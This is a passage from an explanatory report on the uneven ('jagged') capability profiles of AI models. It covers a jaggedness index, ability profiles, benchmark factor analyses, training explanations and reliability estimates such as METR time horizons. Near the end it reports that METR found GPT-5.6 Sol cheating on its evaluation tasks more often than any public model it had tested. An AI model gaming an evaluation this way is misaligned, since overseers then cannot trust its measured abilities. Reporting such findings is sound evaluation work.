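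Morris and colleagues largely accept this. They call jaggedness an inherently human-centred concept, and they use the average of many people as the yardstick because no single person is equally good at everything. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that the difference matters in practice because institutions have long experience with people's uneven abilities but were not designed for a system that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging whether the person asking means harm.

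Unevenness can also be defined without comparing AI with people. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents tasks as positions on a line, with points scattered at random to mark the tasks an AI system gets right. Between two points the system has to interpolate, so its errors are small near a point and large in the middle of a gap. In the basic version of the model, doubling the length of a gap doubles the expected squared error at its midpoint. More points make the gaps shorter on average, but some gaps remain several times longer than the rest, and the user can't see where they are. Under this definition, a system is jagged if its reliability changes sharply between neighbouring tasks, however well people do them, though people still have to judge which tasks are neighbours.

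### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues turn the comparison with people into a number. For each task, they work out how far the model is from the human average, measured in standard deviations, a standard unit for how widely people's scores are spread:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation.

They then clip the results, so that any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise a single task at which machines are vastly superhuman could swamp all the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's clipped z-scores:

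J = √(average of (z − average z)²).

J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. With a limit of 3, J can't exceed 3.

Their worked example uses the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
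| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the distance from −1.02 to 1.99 is 3.01, so J is about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the distance is 1.82, so J is 0.91. The newer model is smoother by this measure because it improved much more in visual reasoning, where the older model was weak, than in mathematics.

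Morris and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration and leave proper estimates to later work. Other reasonable choices give quite different results.

| Choice | J for Gemini 2.5 Pro | J for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Clip at 2 instead of 3 | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Compare mathematics with the general public | 2.01 | 1.27 |
| Add a third task with z = −2 for both models | 1.70 | 1.76 |

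The third row concerns the baseline. The human average for the AIME comes from students good enough to enter, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. The average for the puzzles does not come from experts. Most adults would solve very few AIME problems, so a baseline drawn from the public would probably put both models at the limit of 3.

The last row reverses the trend. If both models also scored two standard deviations below people on a third task, the newer model would be slightly more jagged, because its other scores are now further from its score on that task.

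The tests' maximum scores also affect J. Nobody can score more than 15 on the AIME or 100% on ARC-AGI-1, so z can't exceed 2.50 on the first or 1.57 on the second. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47 instead of 0. ARC Prize lists 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for the leading models of November 2026, and with a perfect AIME score their J would be 0.50. A fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 to 0.50 would look like steady progress towards a human profile, although much of it would come from models nearing the maximum scores. Meanwhile, Astra trails people by about 40 points on the picture questions.

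Models have improved quickly in some weak areas, such as choosing experiments, as the TasteVal trend suggests. To find out whether their abilities are becoming more even overall, researchers would need to give the same broad set of tasks to people and to each new generation of models.

### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which is based on more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a total of 100 means matching a well-educated adult in all ten.

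| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The sharpest contrast is between knowledge and the ability to store long-term memories. GPT-5 knew nearly everything on the list of what an educated adult should know. But it got no points for tasks such as repeating an address the user had mentioned earlier in the day, or applying a format agreed on that week.

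The knowledge score is a poor measure of superhuman recall. The questions cover what most well-educated people have come across, and a model that knows a hundred times more still scores at most 10. The profile therefore shows a model's weaknesses but understates its greatest strengths.

Hendrycks and colleagues also give no human profile to compare with GPT-5's. They acknowledge that a score of 100 describes someone who has mastered everything on their list, which few adults have. An ordinary adult would also score low in some areas, and without knowing how low, we can't say how unusual GPT-5's profile is.

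The zero for memory depends partly on what counts as the model. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as workarounds that hide a missing ability. By this reasoning, an assistant that could look up the address in its saved notes would still lack a long-term memory. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system is the right way to decide whether to rely on an assistant, though testing the model without tools is more informative about what training has achieved.

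How capable GPT-5 looks overall depends on how its scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so strength in one area can't make up for a complete failure in another. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, while the paper's geometric mean is 1.9%.

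In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both much older than Astra. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a better-controlled version in March 2026. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then score each system on each ability by the percentage of people it outperformed. The results would also show how uneven people's abilities are. So far the proposal's only profiles are of imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues note that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social understanding and the monitoring of one's own thinking.

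Even a well-established human test may measure something different in a model. The Divergent Association Task, a test of creativity, asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) ranks GPT-5.4 first of 55 models on it. But when GPT-5.4 took the test 40 times, it used "quasar" in 39 of its answers and only 98 different words out of a possible 400. The older Command R+ used 351. A person normally takes the test once, so the scoring need not penalise repetition across attempts. GPT-5.4 is good at producing one varied list, but it might repeat itself if someone wanted forty different ideas.

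### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, which one might not expect if their strengths and weaknesses were really separate. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

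Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this first component accounts for about half the variance and gives every benchmark listed a positive weight. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

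The size of the common factor varies with the tests and models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. In an earlier study of 591 models, it explained 66%. *ADELE technical blog* mentions another study that found three factors instead of one.

Part of the factor reflects progress over time. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that spans those years will show high correlations even between unrelated abilities. Krakauer's figure fell to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The second factor in that group seemed to separate deep search from broad recall, which would fit the idea that the two are distinct strengths. But the group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to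 confirm a second factor.

A strong common factor is entirely compatible with an uneven profile. Suppose three models and a group of adults take two tests.

| | Specialist knowledge | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% |
| Model C | 60% | 50% |
| Average adult | 3% | 93% |

The models' scores rise in perfect step, so one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet every model is far above the adults in knowledge and far below them on pictures. The analysis misses this because it starts by subtracting the models' average on each test, which removes any strength or weakness that all of them share. One can write each score as a sum:

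score = models' average on the test + (test's weight × model's general capability) + remainder.

The common factor is the middle term. The gap between models and people is mainly in the first term, and Claude's peculiarities are in the remainder. Epoch AI's result is therefore evidence that models have similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether those patterns resemble a person's.

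It also leaves open why the factor exists, for which Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar scores. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. In that world, a weakness would persist until someone worked on it.

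Developers can't deliberately work on weaknesses that nobody measures. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) found in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that the tests Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with three models of late 2025 largely neglected abilities such as social reasoning and the flexibility to change strategy. A common factor calculated from the usual benchmarks may therefore not extend to these abilities.

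### Which results people hear about

A memorable example of a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often. If people ask a model ten million simple questions a day and it gets 99.9% of them right, it still makes 10,000 mistakes a day, and one funny screenshot is enough to give it a reputation for being unable to count. In one memorable case, Mineault and colleagues asked leading models for a web page on which to practise chess endgames, and the models wrote polished code that often displayed impossible positions. The researchers warn that newer models may have fixed this.

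The successes and failures that become famous are exceptional, so public impressions tend to combine a model's best work with its worst. This would make even a model with perfectly even abilities look uneven. Suppose a model is equally good at every task and each test measures its ability with some random error. Its scores on two tests would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations of that error on average, but its best and worst scores on 100 tests would differ by about 5. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyses more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, reports that real scores contain a good deal of such error.

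Unreported failures make the models' strengths look greater than they are, as with the early solutions to Erdős problems. The First Proof mathematics test avoids this by counting every failure. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best system solved six of the ten problems.

The harness can create or remove a weakness. Astra fell well short of people on ARC-AGI-3 unless the harness preserved its reasoning, and OpenAI gave only the higher score in its launch announcement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first. The higher scores are arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move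 ago. The dispute over Apple's puzzles raised a similar problem, since models that could not list thousands of moves could write a program to do it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in OpenAI's announcement changed after publication. The announcement's score for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, changed from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. Changes of this size can reverse the order of two leading models.

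A question's wording also affects whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) argues that accuracy on a single version of each question conceals differences in reliability. For example, one model might answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly however they are phrased, while another answers each of the 100 correctly in 60% of its phrasings. Both would score about 60% on a test with one phrasing per question, even though the second model has the knowledge that the first lacks and just can't produce it every time.

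Finally, test makers look for things that models can't do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without training could solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, so the test leaves out anything that people find impossible. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them. The weaknesses found this way may not last, and the leading models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. A low score on a new test is therefore poor evidence of how many human abilities models lack.

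Selection of this kind can exaggerate a weakness, but only if the weakness is real. If models could see as well as people, it would be very hard to find hundreds of picture questions on which ordinary adults do so much better. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models at the time answered correctly, yet the best models still know far more of the answers than any one person could, so selection can't explain that strength.

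## Why would training produce this profile?

Models are good at recall because pretraining covers far more text than anyone could read, and good at search because a computer can repeat an attempt for as long as someone pays for it. Their weaknesses in planning, overview and error correction have at least five possible causes, which lead to different predictions.

### Traces of next-word prediction

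One early explanation starts from a language model's first training task, predicting likely text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) compare language models to the human spine, which evolved for life on four legs and gives people back pain now that they walk on two. They argue that a model trained this way should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

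McCoy and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. On reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Models also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones that were no more complex. The researchers claimed only that some tasks would be harder for models than others, not that any were impossible.

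Training models to reason weakened this effect without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which did about as well on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones. The gap came back when they made the tasks harder, such as by having the model sort a list in which every word began with "i". It was then better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Models have since broken much harder historical ciphers, so any remaining effect is no longer a serious obstacle there.

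This work helps explain why a model can do one task well and fail at a similar one. It is less useful for explaining failures on long tasks, where the model forgets a constraint or chooses a poor strategy.

### Finished work without the failures

Published text mostly shows the results of work, not the process. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post about GPT-4, points out that the model probably read the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. It saw working programs but not the debugging behind them. Such text gives a model few failed attempts to learn from, as Gowers noted of tidied-up proofs.

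If this is the cause, adding the missing material should help, and some results suggest that it does. Tsui attributes reasoning models' success at correcting planted errors to training text full of words that signal a correction. *Process vs. Product* describes a Google tool that learned from programmers' sequences of edits. Starting from a blank file, it wrote a working skeleton and then added features one by one, much as a programmer would.

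But people learn to do research despite reading the same tidy papers, and reinforcement learning now gives models a vast number of their own failed attempts to learn from. The blog post was fairly sceptical that a model could talk itself through a complex problem step by step, which reasoning models now do. The lack of dead ends in published papers therefore probably explains more about GPT-4 than about Astra.

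### One reward for many steps

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the reward usually comes only at the end. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The model then gets all ten steps right in about 35% of attempts. The simplest form of training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely and every step of a failed attempt less likely. A failed attempt contains about 1.5 wrong steps on average, so training also discourages about 8.5 correct ones.

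Training still works, because these mistakes average out. Attempts with a right fourth step succeed 39% of the time and attempts with a wrong one never do, so over many attempts the right step becomes more likely. Working out which steps led to success or failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds about as often as before, but more than 98 of the 100 steps in an average failed attempt are right.

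This problem is severe for agents. In an example from *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, and the dozens of correct actions that follow get the same penalty. *InT* (2026) warns that over hundreds of steps the noise can overwhelm what the model is supposed to learn.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists four common responses: relying on many attempts, training a second model to grade each step, adding search or checking while the model works, and starting with easier subtasks. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a circular difficulty in grading each step. Assigning blame requires knowing which step was wrong, which is what the grading model is supposed to learn.

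Another remedy is to restart an attempt from the middle. In the ten-step example, if four of eight restarts after step 3 succeed but none of eight restarts after step 4 do, step 4 is very probably the mistake. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a paper from Meta, had models pick out the faulty step themselves and try again from there. The models learned more this way than with the standard method or with restarts at random steps. So they could locate their mistakes well enough to learn from them, at least once they knew the answer was wrong.

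A model also learns nothing from a reward at the end if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of failing 16 times in a row. In small controlled experiments, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that rewards given only at the end could not take a model beyond what it could already do occasionally, while frequent, accurate rewards could teach it things it had almost never done. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from sparse rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

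*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied imitation and reinforcement learning in a tiny model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. A model that imitated example routes memorised which stop usually came next on the way to a given destination, but did not learn to join parts of different routes into a new one. Reinforcement learning worked better because the model found new correct routes and learned from them. But the variety of its routes kept shrinking, even after it had solved every training problem.

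If weak feedback causes the uneven profile, models should do best where a program can check the result and worst where nobody can. Their record in mathematics fits this prediction, but two other results do not fit it well. GPT-6.2 Astra's research designs in political science usually beat those in Snyder's papers, even though no program can grade such designs. Models do badly on the picture questions, even though a program could check the answers, but developers may not have trained them on many questions of that kind. Models can also succeed at some long tasks, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in runs that often lasted more than 15 hours.

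### Little need to prune

Gowers suggested that models have little incentive to rule out approaches early. A reward for the right answer is the same whether the model reached it after three dead ends or three hundred. Better judgement therefore increases the reward only when poor judgement would make the model fail, for example by running out of tokens.

The table shows how much this matters if an attempt has room for 40 independent lines of thought.

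| Problem | Judgement | Chance that each line of thought works | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Poor | 20% | 99.99% |
| Easy | Good | 40% | almost 100% |
| Hard | Poor | 1% | 33% |
| Hard | Good | 5% | 87% |

Good judgement makes almost no difference to the reward on the easy problem, but more than doubles the chance of success on the hard one. So if models don't prune because training puts too little pressure on them to do so, they should learn to when developers train them on harder problems or with tighter limits.

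There is little direct evidence for or against this. The model used too few tokens on the average result in OpenAI's October release to have tried everything, so it had already developed some pruning. Gowers reports that experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then realised that a suitable colleague with the right small hint could have found it quite easily. One would expect this reaction whether the model tried many standard ideas until one worked or recognised the right one immediately.

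A lack of pressure to prune also can't explain lapses that involve no search, such as when Kimi K3 lost track of its stock and placed the same order six times.

### One token at a time

A model writes its answer token by token and does not delete what it has written. Some critics conclude that long answers must be unreliable, because if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states a strong version of this argument, in which the model cannot undo an early error, which may spread through the rest of its reasoning.

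*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that errors are not spread evenly. Grammar and context make most tokens nearly certain, and the outcome depends on a few key ones. If a 1,000-token answer has ten key tokens with a 2% error rate and the rest are almost never wrong, the whole answer is right about 82% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, the answer would be right about 0.004% of the time.

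A model can also correct an error by writing that an earlier line was wrong and continuing from a corrected version, as reasoning models usually did with Tsui's planted errors. Larger changes of approach may be less successful. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such changes were rare in models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and were generally associated with lower accuracy.

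Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, shifted the argument from writing to training. They accept that a program can in principle produce any text one token at a time, because the probability of a whole text is a product:

P(whole text) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

A perfect predictor would therefore write perfectly planned text. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that training always produces an accurate predictor.

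One study used the same kind of branching map as *The Depth Ceiling*. Suppose the route from A to T goes through K and R. During training, the model predicts each stop after seeing the correct stops before it. To predict R, it only has to look up the link that starts at K. Choosing K is the only step that requires working back from T. The model soon learns the look-ups, but they don't help it learn to plan, and only one token per example is left to train that skill. When the model has to write a route itself, it picks a branch at random, so with five branches it is right one time in five.

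Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The failure occurred in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in Mamba, a quite different design. Training a model to predict several tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones solved the problem in some cases. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that models trained the ordinary way did poorly on all four map sizes tested. Only a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens scored perfectly on the largest.

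The main critic, Frydenlund (2025), made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. One method was to hide or replace some of the correct stops during training. If K is hidden, the model can't find R by looking up a single link, so it has to work back from T. Working back from T is also part of choosing K, so the model can learn the task in pieces. Frydenlund calls the wider claim about next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", but found that the remedies worked less well as maps grew.

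Frydenlund has the stronger argument about language models in general. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, so a model can probably learn to look a short way ahead before it has to look further. Models can also write out their reasoning, and models that Xu and colleagues trained to do this solved twenty-step routes. Still, next-token training can be a poor way to teach a model to look ahead without writing out its reasoning.

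### Plans inside the model

Researchers can test for silent planning by changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether later words change. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity that represented "rabbit" was present before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the plan had affected the middle of the line as well as its last word.

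Maar and colleagues report similar planning in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion parameters. Two other studies found less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 on phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest usually wrote "an" when the next word, such as "accountant", required it, and suppressing the model's internal activity for that word made "an" less likely. The two smallest always wrote "a". In couplets, the larger models kept track of the rhyme but did little to fit the preceding words to it.

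*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that several large models' activity at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme, but only Gemma 3 27B used it. The others went back to the last word of the first line when they needed a rhyme. In ordinary prose, any trace of the coming words had faded to baseline by the eighth token.

The studies disagree partly because they intervened at different positions. Maar and colleagues used whichever position had the greatest effect, which could be the rhyming word. Changing the activity at that word would change the rhyme even in a model that planned nothing and only looked back for the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Another of their tests is stronger evidence of planning. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It chose a word with the intended rhyme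 more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

These results show that a model trained on next-token prediction can plan ahead. But the rhyme in these couplets was only about eight tokens away, so the results don't show planning on the scale of a research project.

### No lasting learning after release

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release, so its work for users does not change them. A researcher who wastes a month on a bad method will probably recognise a similar one later, but a model will not unless its context window contains a note about the earlier failure.

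This would explain why models repeat mistakes they have already corrected, as GLM-5.3-Flash did after five days, but not why they make mistakes in the first minute of a job. It also predicts that models should compare best with people who are new to a task. TasteVal compared models with experts who had at most 16 hours to read about each subject, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts. It might not have beaten people who had worked on the same problem for a year.

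Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that people actively seek information while language models passively predict tokens. This is true of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model does act and learn from the results, but only until its release. People also seem to need far fewer examples than models do. *Process vs. Product* notes that the Go program AlphaGo studied tens of millions of games. Someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000. If models learn this slowly, letting them update their parameters while they work might not be enough, because one bad month would provide too little data.

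### Which causes would fade with more training

More training of the current kind should make up for the lack of dead ends in published text, because models generate dead ends of their own. It should also teach them to prune unpromising paths if the problems get harder. Silent planning improves with model size in some tests, though a different training objective might improve it faster. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could help too. In pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still sees it before predicting "accountant", but in reinforcement learning the model has to continue from its own "a".

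More attempts would only partly improve credit assignment. They average out the noise, but long attempts take a lot of compute, and adding more doesn't help if nobody can judge the results. Training a model to choose research questions would require another source of feedback, such as experts' verdicts or the later success of projects. Lasting learning also needs a different method, because training that ends at release can't include what happens afterwards.

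### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could train several copies of one model with the same amount of computing and change one thing in each. Gowers, for example, proposes rewarding a model for solving a problem but penalising it for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature. He also suggests testing weaker models that have seen less of the mathematical literature and so have fewer existing arguments to recall.

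| Change in training | Proposed cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Add drafts, laboratory notebooks and other records of failed work | Published text hides dead ends | The model leaves bad approaches sooner, even in unfamiliar fields |
| Reward individual steps | Weak credit assignment | The gains are largest on long problems |
| Penalise dead ends | Little pressure to prune | The model solves more problems that have many plausible approaches |
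| Predict several tokens at once | Next-token training | The model makes better first moves when it can't write out its reasoning |
| Update the parameters after each problem | No lasting learning | The model does no better on the first problem in a series but much better on the twentieth |

The penalty for dead ends would need careful design. Suppose a solution earns 1 point and each dead end subtracts 0.01. A model that explores 60 dead ends on a hard problem and solves it 30% of the time scores 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 points on average. It would score higher by giving up immediately and getting zero, so training would teach it to abandon the problems that call for good judgement.

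Penalizing dead ends only when the model succeeds avoids this. The same model would score 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.12 points, and cutting its dead ends to 20 would double its score to 0.24.

Some dead ends are worth exploring. Gowers describes one way to find a counterexample, which is to try to prove that none exists and see where the proof fails. The researchers would therefore have to count solved problems as well as dead ends, because a model that explored fewer dead ends but also solved fewer problems would have become more cautious without judging any better.

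## What does the profile mean for reliability?

A long job gives even a rare mistake many chances to happen, so whether the finished work is right depends heavily on how many mistakes the model catches.

### Mistakes over many steps

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. In general,

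chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n,

where e is the chance of a mistake at each step, c is the share of mistakes the agent catches and repairs, and n is the number of steps. The table uses a 1% chance of a mistake.

| Steps | Catches none | Catches half | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

An agent that never corrected its mistakes would have to get 99.9% of its steps right to match one that gets 99% right and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes. A short test would barely distinguish 99% from 99.9%, even though that difference decides whether a long job succeeds.

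The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, that every uncaught mistake ruins the job, and that checking never spoils a correct step. The 37% estimate may be too low because many real mistakes are harmless, such as a misspelt street name in a note to a caterer who knows the way. An agent may also fail to repair the mistakes it notices, so 90% may be too high. If it notices 90% of its mistakes but repairs only half of those, it would succeed 58% of the time. Checking can also turn correct work into errors, as happened when GPT-4 reviewed its own mathematics. An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes but spoils one correct step in 200 would succeed 55% of the time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of self-correction count the correct answers a model spoils as well as the errors it repairs.

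Agents may also catch far fewer than 90% of their mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six agents that operate a computer across several applications. Each agent took over its own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the original mistake, with no warning that anything was wrong. Kimi K3 recognised between 7.8% and 18.5% of the errors. If it caught and repaired that share of all its mistakes, its success rate over 100 steps would rise only from 37% to between 40% and 44%. Even that estimate is too high, because most runs still failed after the agent recognised the error. Agents often left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

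The test probably understates how often Kimi K3 catches mistakes in general, because it used only failed runs, and a mistake the model had caught and fixed would usually not have led to failure. The results still suggest that doing a task and noticing errors are separate skills. When the models started from scratch on another set of tasks, Kimi K3 solved 66.9% in at least one of three attempts, and a weaker model, OpenCUA-72B, solved 5.1%. Yet OpenCUA-72B recognised a larger share of its own errors, between 14.1% and 26.1%. Its errors may have been more obvious, since it failed on much easier tasks.

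### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty by the time a person needs, and the agent itself may take more or less time.

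Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed this mainly to models becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes, and improving at reasoning and tool use. So better error correction seems to be partly why models can now do longer tasks.

The most recent comparable figures are from the spring of 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists them from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, which is about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32).

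| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a steady failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

The uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours.

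*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success rates fall regularly with task length, like radioactive decay. With a steady failure rate, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, would have had an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was fairly close, at 15 minutes. For the models in the table, the 80% horizon is much shorter than a steady failure rate would give.

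An uneven profile would limit a model's reliability. If a fifth of one-hour tasks require something a model can't do, its success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 80%, however rarely it fails on the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

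Errors in measuring how long people take to do the tasks may also explain part of the gap. In a March analysis, METR (2026) noted that such errors tend to make the 80% horizon look too short and the 50% horizon of the most capable models look too long.

Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%, but METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview to 99% gives a horizon of between three and four minutes, compared with 17.4 hours at 50%. This estimate is too far from the data to be reliable, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

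Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. A system can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

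Newer models have been harder to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on its usual harness. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

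All of these figures come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

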